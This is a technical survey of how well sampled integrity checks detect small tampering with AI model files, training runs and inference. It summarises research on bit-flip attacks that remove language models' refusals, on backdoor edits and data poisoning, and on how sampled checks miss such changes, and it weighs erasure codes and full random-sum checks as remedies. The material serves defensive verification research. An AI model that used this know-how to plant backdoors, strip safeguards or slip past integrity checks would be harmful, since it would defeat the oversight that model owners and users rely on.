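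Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as slight, which their figures support better for Qwen than for Llama. After the change, Qwen3-8B still solved 81% to 85% of a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 36% or 37% of trivia questions, compared with 61% to 67% after 50 PrisonBreak-style flips in the same comparison. A user might well notice a loss of that size. The experiment also targeted only two questions, so it does not establish how many changes would slant a model's answers on a whole subject.

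A change can also make answers longer without making them much worse, which costs money for customers who pay by the token (a word or part of a word). Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a small set of routing parameters decides which parts of the network, called experts, process each piece of text. Some experts are active mainly when an answer is about to end. Switching off fewer than four of them on average made answers about 60 times as long, and in the worst cases 87 times. Most of the tests capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so a ratio of 87 is possible in those tests only if the normal answer was about a dozen tokens long. The researchers then lengthened answers in four models by flipping bits of routing parameters.

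### Edits that touch many parameters in few places

A change that uses few training examples and edits few layers can still alter many parameters, which makes it easier for a sampled check to detect. *BadEdit* (2024) describes inserting backdoors into two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by rewriting parts of a few layers. The method needs only 15 example texts and reduces the models' performance on the tasks in question by less than 1%, while some earlier methods reduced it by more than 80%.

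An edit that rewrites a single matrix can change many blocks. In GPT-J, a typical matrix targeted by such edits has 4,096 by 16,384 entries, or 67 million parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 32,768 blocks, about 1.1% of the model. If the edit changes most of these entries, however slightly, a check of 460 blocks will find it more than 99% of the time. In a much larger model, a matrix of this size would be a smaller share of the file, so changes to it would be easier to miss. Someone who wants to get past a sampled check still has good reason to prefer a few large changes to many tiny ones.

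### How few training documents are enough

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training data, by publishing documents that pair a trigger phrase with the desired behaviour. A model that trains on them learns the connection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that the number of documents needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough in every case. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In the main experiments the backdoor only made the model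 produce gibberish, so 250 documents may not be enough for more complicated behaviour.

The same number of documents becomes harder to find as the dataset grows. Suppose each token takes four bytes and the 250 documents fill 500 blocks of 4,096 bytes. In a dataset of 6 billion tokens, 460 random checks would include at least one of these blocks about 4% of the time. With 260 billion tokens, the chance falls to 0.09%.

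Even these odds assume that someone altered the dataset after its owner made the trusted reference. In the usual scenario, the attacker puts the documents on the web and the owner collects them with the rest of the data before making the reference. Every check will then pass, even one that reads all the blocks, as with a model altered before tagging. If an intruder gets into the stored dataset later and inserts a document in the middle of a file, the text after it shifts and all the later blocks change, which a sampled check would probably detect. To keep the corruption small, the intruder would have to overwrite existing text with poisoned text of the same length.

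### How far the counts apply to a stored file

Most of the experiments on parameters assume that the attacker knows all of them. This is realistic for a stored model, because a provider that holds the file can read it, and many models are public. It is less realistic for an outsider attacking a model that its developer keeps secret. Coalson and colleagues tested how well bit flips chosen on a known model work on an unknown but related one. Flips chosen on an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 8B made the finished model comply with 70% of harmful requests, but between less closely related models the figure was under 20%. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports stronger carry-over to models that also process images. The researchers chose a bit in a language model, then flipped the bit at the same position in an image-and-text model built on it. Accuracy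 fell by at least half in the combinations they tested. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the parameters.

Many of the papers are about a different kind of intruder, one who cannot write to the file but can cause faults in the memory of the machine that runs the model. There is less physical evidence for this attack than the number of papers suggests. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate such faults in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. It reported eight bit flips on one Nvidia GPU, the A6000, and none on two others. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of one parameter reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to 0.1% or less. These are the worst results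 from 50 attempts per network, each on a different parameter, although eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

Coalson and colleagues later used the same type of GPU to remove the refusals of five language models with 19 to 25 flips. The altered models complied with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues produced their flips on a computer with DDR3 memory, which manufacturers replaced long ago. The tests in *SBFA* did not involve faulty hardware. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that most earlier work on backdoors assumed that an attacker can flip any bit, but the vulnerable bits differ from chip to chip, so a backdoor that works on one machine may fail on another.

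Both GPU experiments also worked only if the owner had turned off error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that this protection was enough to stop all four earlier attacks on GPU memory, and presents a stronger attack aimed at GPUs that use it.

None of these obstacles protects a stored file. An intruder with write access can set any parameter to any value, and so needs no more changes than the experiments did, and perhaps fewer. However, a fault that occurs in memory after loading does not change the stored file, so no check of that file will reveal it.

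The published counts also don't establish the smallest change that could work. They come from particular search methods, often with the best of several runs reported, and a better search may find a smaller set. They show that changes of this size can be harmful in the models tested, but a verifier can't safely assume that smaller changes are harmless.

The number of changed parameters is an upper limit on $m$, because several may share a block. For the super weights, $m$ can be counted exactly from their published positions. For example, the four in OLMo-7B are in four different layers and therefore in four different blocks. The table assumes blocks of 4,096 bytes.

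| Change | Corrupted blocks ($m$) | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One super weight removed from Llama-7B | 1 | No meaningful text | Apple |
| One bit flipped in any of seven language models (bfloat16) | 1 | MMLU accuracy falls to 0% | Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* |
| One bit flipped in a full-precision image classifier | 1 | Backdoor works 99.6% of the time on average | Li and colleagues |
| One bit flipped in a quantized image classifier | 1 | Backdoor works 98.9% of the time on average | *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* |
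| Four super weights set to zero in OLMo-7B | 4 | Perplexity rises about 4,400-fold | Subramanian and colleagues |
| 3 to 14 bits flipped in one of three language models | At most 14 | Chosen false answers to two questions | Guo and colleagues, *TFL* |
| 5 to 25 bits flipped in one of ten language models | At most 25 | Complies with 80% to 98% of harmful requests | Coalson and colleagues |
| 100 chosen parameters shifted in ResNet-34 | At most 100 | ImageNet accuracy falls from 72.5% to 0.1% | Sun and colleagues |
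| About 250 poisoned documents overwritten into a training dataset | Roughly 250 to 750, at one to three blocks each | Backdoor in the model trained on it | Souly and colleagues |
| Layer edit in GPT-J | About 33,000 for each matrix rewritten | Backdoor, with under 1% loss of performance | *BadEdit* |

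## How do published sampled checks of models perform against small changes?

Several research groups have built sampled checks for neural networks. Some check a stored model, while others check the computation that trained a model or produced one of its answers. The units they sample range from rows of parameters to stretches of training. The groups report high detection rates, but mostly for corruption that affects a large share of the units. If only one unit is corrupted, the chance $P$ of catching it is $k/N$, the share of units that the verifier checks.

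### Rows of a stored model

In *Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing*, Cao, Shen and colleagues use tags to protect a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The owner splits each parameter into three random numbers that add up to it and gives each of three cloud servers two of them, so no server can read the model alone. Each layer's parameters form a grid, and the owner computes a tag for every row on every server. To run a check, the owner or a user picks random rows and asks all three servers to prove they still have them.

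If 2% of the rows are corrupted and the verifier checks 30%, the scheme detects the corruption at least 99.9% of the time. In another example, with 32 corrupted rows, the verifier has to check 60 rows per server for 95% detection and 90 for 99%. These figures come from the earlier lower bound on $P$, $1 - (1 - m/N)^k$, where $N$ and $k$ count the rows on all three servers. The network's five layers have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 rows, or 635 in total, so $N$ is 1,905. With this value, the formula reproduces the figures for 32 corrupted rows.

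If only one row on one server is corrupted, a verifier who checks 30% of the rows finds it 30% of the time, whatever $N$ is. The formula gives 26% because it is a lower bound. With 90 rows per server, the chance is 14%. If an intruder changes the same row on all three servers, the chance at a 30% sampling rate is still 30%, because the verifier sends all three the same row numbers. The formula gives 59% in this case because it treats the servers as three separate chances of detection.

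Cao and colleagues assume that the servers never alter the model deliberately and that any damage comes from technical failures or natural disasters. One row damaged this way may well be harmless, since networks tolerate most random damage. But the researchers also criticise checks of a model's answers for missing subtle parameter changes, which may cause errors only on certain inputs. Such a change could fit in a single row, where their own scheme would miss it 70% of the time.

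Their network has only 44,190 parameters, so its owner could check every row. Computing the tags took 90 seconds on a desktop computer, but at the same speed, tagging the 7-billion-parameter example model would take about 165 days.

### Blocks of a fine-tuning run

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE to audit fine-tuning. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block of layers and training steps, and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what it ran, recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved values. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider knows the design and may cheat deliberately, confining its changes to as few blocks as possible.

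They calculate detection probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. Their standard blocks cover four layers and eight steps. The table's smaller blocks cover half as many steps for data poisoning and half as many layers for the other attacks.

| Attack | Blocks checked | Detection, standard blocks | Detection, smaller blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
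| Skip half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% | – |
| Skip a quarter of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% | – |
| Replace all layers | 20%, at random | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Replace 75% of the layers | 20%, at random | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% | 59.0% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Modify 20% of the parameters | 30%, at random | 51.4% | 76.3% |
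| Modify 10% of the parameters | 50%, at random | 50.0% | 74.9% |

A customer who checks half of all the blocks may have only an even chance of detecting a change to 10% of the parameters, or about 800 million numbers. That many parameters fit into three or four neighbouring layers, so an attacker can confine the changes to one block. The recomputed values won't match if the customer checks that block, but a check of only other blocks will pass however many parameters have changed. Altering a single parameter in the block therefore carries about the same risk of detection as altering 800 million.

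With two-layer blocks, the larger change spreads over two blocks, and the chance of detecting it rises to about 75%. A single altered parameter still occupies only one block, so smaller blocks do not raise the chance of detecting it at the same sampling rate.

The comparison must allow for small differences, because different chips round numbers differently. An attacker might try to hide a change within this tolerance. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest parameter changes that would plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer, and found that these changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. They also tried two published methods of inserting backdoors, including BadEdit, on four neighbouring layers. When the model was divided into two-layer blocks, each backdoor changed two blocks, and its effect was obvious in both. A customer who checked 10% of the blocks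 would check at least one of these two only 19% of the time.

If the check misses a tampered block, the block's effects stay in the model because training continues from the altered parameters. The provider can compute every later block honestly. The tampered block's hashes then serve as the reference for its neighbours, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, so checking more neighbours will not expose it.

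Jin and colleagues advise extremely cautious customers to check every block. This example has about 130 blocks, and one TEE takes 48 seconds to check each, so checking them all takes about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training itself. Several TEEs can share the work.

Checking only the input blocks takes less effort, and it works very well against data poisoning because the customer has hashes of the agreed training data. There are only 16 input blocks, so a customer who can check as many as 10% of all blocks can check 13 or 14 of these, which explains the 97.8% in the table. Even if only one input block contained poisoned data, the customer would catch it more than 80% of the time. Direct edits to parameters can be in any block, so checking only the input blocks doesn't work for them.

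### Segments of a training run

*SciCheck* has a verifier repeat ten randomly chosen 50-step segments of a training run and compare the resulting parameters with those the trainer recorded. In tests on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the verifier rejected every run that was half fabricated. It accepted 2% to 4% of runs that were 30% fabricated, and 31% to 47% of runs that were 10% fabricated.

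A trainer who tampers with just one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, gets caught only 12% of the time in the shortest runs, which had 83 segments, and 1.5% of the time in the longest, which had about 660. For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier has to check 29 segments when a tenth of the run is fabricated, but about 630, or 95% of them, when one segment in the longest runs is bad.

A verifier may draw the bad segment and still fail to detect the problem. Some calculations on GPUs give slightly different results each time, so the verifier has to accept some error, measured as a share of how far the parameters moved during the segment. For the image classifier, this tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. In one test, the verifier drew a segment in which the trainer had computed only the first 35 of 50 steps. The error was 58%, below the tolerance of 65%, so the fabricated run passed.

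SciCheck also screens statistics from every training step, but this wouldn't help against a single bad segment. The screen rejects a run if more than 30% of its steps look abnormal, or if the run's average for one measure of the training signal is less than 40% of the verifier's own. One segment is at most 1.2% of a run. The protocol doesn't yet require the segments to form a chain that ends in the submitted model. A trainer could therefore pass every spot check and submit a different model, although the researchers point out that comparing the recorded hashes would fix this.

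For networks this small, sampling saves little because the verifier already trains a complete reference model. In total, verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run. Published timings for a mid-sized network suggest that repeating every segment would add about 25 seconds to the 52 that verification already takes. The trainer would have to keep 2.3 gigabytes of checkpoints instead of 140 megabytes. With a large language model, repeating the whole run would take far too much computation to do routinely.

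Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had already looked for an approach that needs less computation and would work for large models. The trainer gives the verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether the trainer used the data claimed for each segment by testing 1% of it. This takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training. In experiments with GPT-2, the method detected cases where the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the data.

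Choi and colleagues say that a check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few places. If one document is missing, the verifier has only a 1% chance of testing it, and one document would hardly affect the result anyway.

Undeclared data is harder still to detect, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Repeating a segment of training can reveal it, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating one at random would find a single bad segment 5.6% of the time. A large addition also makes the parameters move unusually far during its segment, which helps the verifier choose which one to repeat. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, roughly 50 times the half a million assumed earlier for 250 poisoned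 documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights.

### Paths through a single answer

A customer may also want to know whether an answer came from the agreed model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that samples the computation behind one answer. The verifier starts with a trusted commitment to the correct weights. When the provider computes an answer, it commits to the output of every neuron before it knows which ones the verifier will check. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and recalculates its output from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the calculation there, continuing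 back through the layers until it reaches the input.

This takes the provider milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof of one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes.

The formal guarantee covers a provider who runs a model other than the agreed one and commits honestly to that model's neuron outputs. It requires that the two models' neuron outputs be far apart whenever their answers differ sufficiently, and that the sampled path be able to detect the difference. If each condition can fail with a small probability, the chance that the substitution goes undetected is at most the sum of those two probabilities. The guarantee doesn't apply when the two models give nearly the same answer. It therefore doesn't cover a backdoored copy of the agreed model on ordinary questions, where the copy behaves like the original.

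When someone enters the trigger, the two answers do differ, but a sampled path may still miss the cause. If the provider has altered one weight, the neuron that uses it has an output that doesn't fit the correct weights. The provider computes all the later neurons correctly from this wrong value, so they pass the check. The verifier notices the change only if its path goes through the neuron with the altered weight. Anchuri and colleagues show that a verifier who checks one path detects a single tampered neuron in a layer of $N$ with probability $1/N$. In a layer of 4,096 neurons that is 0.024%, and the verifier would need about 18,900 paths for a 99% chance of detecting it.

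Their experiments support using the method to tell apart models that behave very differently. They compared an image classifier trained on dogs and cats with one trained on dogs and squirrels, and compared versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. Every path they tested showed a difference. They then tried three ways of forging neuron outputs to fit a false answer, and none succeeded across millions of paths. However, they stress that stronger attacks may exist and leave protecting language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

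### When the risk of detection is enough

All five schemes do much better against large-scale corruption than against a single corrupted unit:

| Scheme | Large-scale corruption | Detection | One corrupted unit | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 2% of rows, with 30% checked | At least 99.9% | One row, with 30% checked | 30% |
| Jin and colleagues | Half of the steps skipped, with 5% of blocks checked | 99.3% | One block, with 5% checked | 5% |
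| *SciCheck* | Half of the run fabricated, with ten segments checked | Every run tested | One segment, with ten checked | 1.5% to 12% |
| Choi and colleagues | Undeclared data in every segment, with one repeated | Nearly certain | One segment of 18, with one repeated | 5.6% |
| Anchuri and colleagues | A model that behaves very differently, with one path | Every path tested | One neuron in a layer of 4,096, with one path | 0.024% |

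Defenders of sampling can reply that a provider who cheats to save money has to cheat on a large scale. Skipping a single training step or running one layer of a cheaper model saves almost nothing. Jin and colleagues therefore advise customers to estimate the smallest substitution that would be profitable for the provider and to choose a sampling rate high enough to catch it. Checking 5% of the blocks is enough to catch a provider who skips half of the training.

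Repeated use strengthens this argument. Suppose a provider answers a million requests and uses a cheaper model for 1% of them. If the customer audits a random 1% of requests, about 100 audits will check a substituted answer. If each of those audits has a 5% chance of detecting the substitution, the provider has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. Anchuri and colleagues regard a low detection rate per request as acceptable in such settings, especially if the provider faces a penalty or gets paid only when an answer passes the check.

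As before, the penalty needed to deter a provider who weighs only expected gains and losses is the gain divided by $P$. When $P$ is 99.3%, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain. At 5% it has to be 20 times as large, and at 0.024% about 4,100 times. Choi and colleagues model the trainer as a "covert adversary", who lies only when the lie will probably go unnoticed. But this trainer would correctly conclude that changing a few documents carries little risk.

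Very large penalties also require a check that hardly ever accuses an honest trainer. SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of its image classifier, though none for the other two types of network. An honest trainer might refuse a job that carried that risk of a penalty many times the job's value.

Repeated audits can also expose a small change if the provider uses the altered model for every request. If one neuron in a layer of 4,096 were altered, the chance of detection would reach 50% after about 2,800 single-path audits. A provider could avoid this by running the altered model only for selected users or requests. The customer doesn't get repeated chances to catch a tampered training block, because the tampering happens once and its effect remains in the finished model.

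Deterrence is also weaker when the person who tampers doesn't bear the penalty. One of Jin and colleagues' examples is a malicious employee of the provider who adds a backdoor to the training data and removes the evidence after training. If the tampering were discovered, the company would be penalized, while the employee may already have gained far more from the backdoor than any saving on computation. Penalties also can't prevent the hardware faults and disasters that Cao and colleagues had in mind. A check is useful against that kind of damage only if it finds the corrupted rows.

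## Can error-correcting codes or random sums make a small change count?

A sampled check misses small corruptions because it leaves most of the file unread. Cryptographers have found two algebraic solutions. The owner can add redundancy before storing the file, then use it to repair any corruption too small for the check to find. Alternatively, the server can combine every block into a single sum, which will almost certainly be wrong if even one block has changed.

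### How an erasure code repairs blocks

An erasure code adds blocks computed from the original ones, so that the owner can rebuild a limited number of lost blocks. Reed–Solomon codes do this with polynomials. In a (6,4) Reed–Solomon code, four data blocks become six stored blocks, and any four of the six are enough to recover the data. The encoder finds the polynomial of degree at most three that equals the four data blocks at the points 1 to 4, and stores its values at 5 and 6 as check blocks. For data blocks $b_1$ to $b_4$, the check blocks are

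$$r_1 = 4b_4 - 6b_3 + 4b_2 - b_1, \qquad r_2 = 4r_1 - 6b_4 + 4b_3 - b_2,$$

modulo a prime. With the prime 101 and data blocks 3, 8, 5 and 10, the check blocks are 39 and 7. If the server loses the 8 and the 5, the owner puts the other four numbers into the two equations and solves them for the two missing blocks.

This works only if the owner knows which blocks are bad. Suppose the server returns 9 instead of 8. If the owner decodes from the first four blocks, the result will contain the 9, with no sign that anything is wrong. Tags solve this because the owner can treat any block that doesn't match its tag as missing. Without tags, the code can correct only half as many blocks, in this example one wrong block instead of two missing ones.

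An attacker could also recompute the check blocks to fit the altered data. Changing the 8 to 9 turns the check blocks into 43 and 22, so three of the six stored blocks change. Any two different valid encodings under an $(n,k)$ Reed–Solomon code differ in at least $n-k+1$ blocks. If a single code covered a whole file and doubled its length, the encoding of an altered model would differ from the original in more than half of its blocks. A check of seven tagged blocks would then detect the change 99% of the time. An attacker who leaves the check blocks alone changes fewer blocks, but the owner can repair the damage.

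Curtmola and colleagues combined such codes with PDP to get a guarantee that Ateniese and colleagues later named $\delta$-robustness. The owner will very probably detect the corruption if the server corrupts more than a fraction $\delta$ of the encoded file, and will very probably be able to recover the original if the server corrupts $\delta$ or less.

As a cautious setting, Shacham and Waters suggest a code that doubles the file's size and challenges of 80 blocks. Any half of the encoded blocks is enough to recover the file, so a server that has lost more than half passes a challenge with probability of about $2^{-80}$. If an error rate of one in a million is acceptable, challenges of 22 blocks are enough. Their proof covers even a server that answers only a small share of challenges correctly. For the example model, the code would add 14 gigabytes of storage.

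### Why the groups must stay secret

Encoding a whole large file with a single code is too slow in practice. Ateniese and colleagues found that Reed–Solomon encoding kept up with a disk only for codes of up to 256 blocks. They therefore divide the file into groups and encode each group separately. With a (140,128) code, every 128 data blocks get 12 check blocks, and the owner can rebuild any 12 missing blocks in a group.

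If the groups are consecutive stretches of the file, an attacker can destroy 13 blocks in one group, which is more than the code can repair. In the 14-gigabyte model, this requires changing 53 kilobytes, and a check of 460 blocks would detect it only 0.16% of the time. With this grouping, the code raises the number of blocks the attacker must corrupt from one to 13, however large the file is.

The owner can prevent this by hiding which blocks belong together. Juels and Kaliski encrypt the encoded file and shuffle its blocks into a secret order. An attacker who can't recognise a group has to corrupt blocks more or less at random, and needs to hit a great many before 13 of them fall in the same group. But in Ateniese and colleagues' disk tests, reading a shuffled file in its original order took about 117 times as long as reading an unshuffled one. Reading a shuffled file in order also shows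 the server which blocks are neighbours, and so which probably form a group. That is a serious weakness for a model, since loading it usually means reading it from beginning to end.

Curtmola and colleagues therefore leave the original data in place, unencrypted. The owner uses a secret key to form each group from blocks scattered across the file, computes the check blocks, then encrypts and shuffles only the check blocks. Because the code is public, an attacker who could read unencrypted check blocks could try combinations of data blocks until one produced a stored check block, which would reveal a group.

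This layout does show the attacker where the check blocks are. Deleting all of them and one data block is certain to damage the file, but it corrupts 8.6% of the encoded file, which a sampled check would almost certainly detect. In simulations, attackers did best by spreading deletions over data and check blocks in proportion to the number of each, and this was barely more effective than attacking a fully shuffled file.

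An attacker now has to corrupt enough blocks to make the file unrecoverable and still escape the check. Ateniese and colleagues give an example with 128,000 data blocks, a (140,128) code and checks of 1,188 blocks. The chances in this table follow from those settings, assuming the attacker corrupts blocks at random.

| Blocks corrupted, out of 140,000 | Chance that the file is unrecoverable | Chance that the check misses the corruption | Chance of both |
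|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,400 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3,000 | 1.1% | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The attacker does best by corrupting about 1,400 blocks, and even then succeeds only about once in 100 billion attempts. This agrees with the paper's reported success rate of below $10^{-10}$. In 2008, Curtmola and colleagues had reported a rate below $10^{-5}$ for the same code with 1,137 blocks checked.

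Ateniese and colleagues describe the improvement as a fall from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-10}$. The first figure seems to be the 1% chance that a check of 460 blocks misses a corruption of 1% of the file. If so, the two figures are not fully comparable, because the second is also lower due to a larger sample. But $10^{-2}$ also understates how often the plain check misses smaller corruptions, since it almost always misses a single altered block.

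In Juels and Kaliski's example, the owner of a 2-gigabyte file adds 32 check blocks to every 223 data blocks, plus a million sentinels, which makes the file about 15% larger. If a server corrupts 0.5% of the encoded file, the chance that the owner can't recover it is less than 1 in 200,000. A challenge that checks 1,000 sentinels detects this corruption at least 71.3% of the time, and 12 challenges all miss it less than once in a million. The 71.3% is cautious because the proof allows for a server that sometimes returns a corrupted block correctly. If corrupted blocks always come back wrong, one challenge detects the corruption 99.3% of the time. Each sentinel works only once, so the owner can run 1,000 challenges, or one a day for nearly three years.

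### What the guarantee means for a model in use

Suppose the company encodes its 14-gigabyte model with the (140,128) code and Curtmola and colleagues' layout. The check blocks take up 1.3 gigabytes, and a check of 1,188 blocks reads 4.9 megabytes. The model has more groups than the file in the example, which gives an attacker more chances to ruin one, but the best attack still succeeds less than once in a billion attempts.

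However, this calculation counts an attack as successful only if the owner can no longer recover the original file. Suppose an intruder removes the model's refusals by flipping 25 bits in 25 blocks, as in the PrisonBreak experiments. The check detects this about 0.8% of the time. The chance that 13 of the altered blocks share a hidden group is below $10^{-40}$, so the company can almost certainly repair the file by decoding it, and the attack counts as a failure. But if the provider's server loads the parameters directly from the stored file, users get the altered model until someone decodes the file or a later check samples one of the 25 blocks.

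Keeping the original data in order and unencrypted makes this more likely, because a server can load the parameters without reading the check blocks. A fully shuffled and encrypted file would force the server to decrypt and reorder it first, but the server could still skip the error correction and load the 25 wrong blocks with the rest.

Proofs of retrievability were never meant to rule this out. *Generic constructions of PoRs from codes and instantiations* (Lavauzelle and Levy-dit-Vehel, 2019) separates verification from extraction, in which the owner retrieves and decodes the file. It adds that extraction doesn't need to be especially efficient, because the purpose of the protocol is to prove that extraction would work. This is reasonable for an archive that people seldom read, but a model in use would need an extraction every time a server loads it.

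That is realistic when the company only stores the model with the provider and runs it on its own machines. These machines have to read the whole file to load it anyway, so checking every block against its tag takes extra computation but little extra reading. Juels and Kaliski assume that the file contains a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. The owner can use it to check whether the recovered copy is correct, and can skip the error correction if the data arrives intact. But checking the MAC or all the tags is a full check, which would detect the 25 altered blocks without an error-correcting code. The error-correcting code adds the ability to repair those blocks when the company has no other copy.

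Some storage systems rebuild a file, such as a model, whenever someone fetches it. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) describes a network that divides each file into chunks, adds redundant ones and spreads them all across many storage providers. The redundant chunks add about 50% to the storage, whereas keeping full copies would take at least three times the original space. A decoder can rebuild the file from any sufficiently large set of chunks. But if it receives just enough chunks and one is corrupted, it will produce a wrong file, like the 9 in the earlier example, so the reader still needs a way to check each chunk.

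Decoding helps the company much less if the provider also runs the model. The provider would need to know which blocks form each group, and a dishonest employee with that knowledge could destroy a group by changing 13 blocks. The company also couldn't tell whether the provider had decoded the file before loading it, or had altered the parameters afterwards.

### Data availability sampling

Blockchains use the same combination of coding and sampling. A blockchain is a public ledger kept by a network of computers, or nodes. Someone who publishes a batch of transactions might hold back part of it, which would prevent others from checking it. Data availability sampling lets nodes test whether the data is available without any of them downloading all of it. The publisher encodes the batch with an erasure code, and each node requests a few randomly chosen pieces from the network. *Robust Distributed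 Arrays* (Feist, Herold and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as central to the plans of the Ethereum blockchain.

If the publisher withheld one transaction from an uncoded batch, a few random requests would probably fail to detect the omission. If the batch is encoded so that any half of the pieces can rebuild it, the publisher has to withhold more than half of the pieces to hide one transaction. The chance that 20 random requests would all succeed is then less than one in a million.

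*TCDA* (2026) reports that the Celestia blockchain encodes its data in two dimensions. In a typical version, a square grid with $k$ pieces on each side grows to $2k$ on each side, and any $k$ pieces of a row or column can rebuild the rest of it. To keep one piece hidden, the publisher must withhold more than $k$ pieces in its row and, for each of these, more than $k$ pieces in the same column. That comes to more than $k^2$ of the $4k^2$ pieces, or over a quarter, so 17 random requests will hit at least one missing piece more than 99% of the time. Ethereum adopted a one-dimensional version, PeerDAS, in its Fusaka update, with each node keeping a few columns of the encoded data.

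No single node collects enough pieces to rebuild the batch. *ZODA* (Evans, Mohnblatt and Angeris, 2024) explains that the method needs enough honest nodes for their combined samples to allow decoding. *TCDA* objects that existing designs such as PeerDAS have no proof that sampling works against an arbitrary number of malicious nodes, although anyone can join an open network under as many identities as they like. Feist and colleagues propose a network structure that they prove robust without assuming that most nodes are honest.

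The publisher might also fill the check pieces with nonsense. Every request would then succeed, but nobody could decode the result. In an older approach, some nodes recompute the whole encoding and publish a proof if they find an error. Evans and colleagues avoid recomputing it by arranging the data in a grid and multiplying each column by a random number, chosen after the publisher has committed to part of the encoding. The rows and columns that a node samples also serve as evidence that the encoding is correct.

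Data availability sampling could show that people can still download a published model in full. It would not show whether the publisher encoded the right parameters or which parameters a company's server is running.

### Random sums over every block

Random multipliers can also expose a small change in a file that has no check blocks. The owner runs the tag protocol from the first section on all $N$ blocks instead of a sample. Each multiplier $c_i$ is a random number between 0 and $p-1$.

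Suppose someone has changed the file, and let $e_i$ be the difference between the altered and the original content of block $i$. In unchanged blocks $e_i$ is zero, but in at least one block, say block $j$, it is not. The change shifts the server's sum of the blocks, $\mu$, by $\sum c_i e_i$, so it remains hidden only if this total is zero modulo $p$. Now take any values for all the multipliers except $c_j$. Because $p$ is prime, $e_j$ has an inverse, and the total is zero only if

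$$c_j = -e_j^{-1} \sum_{i \ne j} c_i e_i.$$

Exactly one of the $p$ possible values of $c_j$ satisfies this equation, so the change stays hidden with probability $1/p$. This probability doesn't depend on the number of corrupted blocks $m$, so a change to one block is as likely to be detected as a change to a million.

An attacker might also alter the tags to fit the new data. This requires the owner's secret $\alpha$, which the attacker can guess with probability $1/p$, so the total chance of escaping detection is at most $2/p$. For an 80-bit prime $p$, that is less than 2 in $10^{24}$.

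The proof requires the corruption to be in place before the server learns the multipliers. Otherwise an attacker could change one block and then choose a change to a second block that cancels the first. The multipliers must also come from a large enough set, because with only $B$ possible values, the chance of missing a change can be as high as $1/B$. Shacham and Waters use 22-bit multipliers, which have about 4 million possible values, when an error rate of one in a million is acceptable.

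The numbers that represent the data must also be smaller than $p$. If one number represented a whole 4,096-byte block, an attacker could add $p$ to it without changing any remainder, so the sum would stay the same. Ateniese and colleagues warn of a similar problem in a version of PDP that uses a public prime, where the server could store only the remainders. Shacham and Waters' ten-byte numbers avoid this. When many of them share a tag, each has its own secret multiplier, and the probability that a changed block goes undetected is still at most $2/p$.

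The full check requires very little communication. Separate ten-byte multipliers for 3.4 million blocks would take 34 megabytes, but the owner can instead send a short random key from which both sides compute them. Shacham and Waters point out that the usual security definition for functions that generate values from a key assumes the key stays secret. Here the owner sends it to the other side, so a security proof needs a stronger, idealised assumption. The answer is no longer than for a sampled check, and the owner can repeat the full check any number of times with the same tags.

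But the server has to read all 14 gigabytes every time. On a 2.8-gigahertz Pentium IV, Ateniese and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds for a full check of 64 megabytes and 0.4 seconds with sampling. The full check took only 1.0 second when the data was already in memory, so the disk was slowing it down. At 1.8 seconds per 64 megabytes, the example model would take six to seven minutes. A drive that reads 3 gigabytes a second could read the file in about five seconds, which makes an occasional full check much more practical than it was in 2011.

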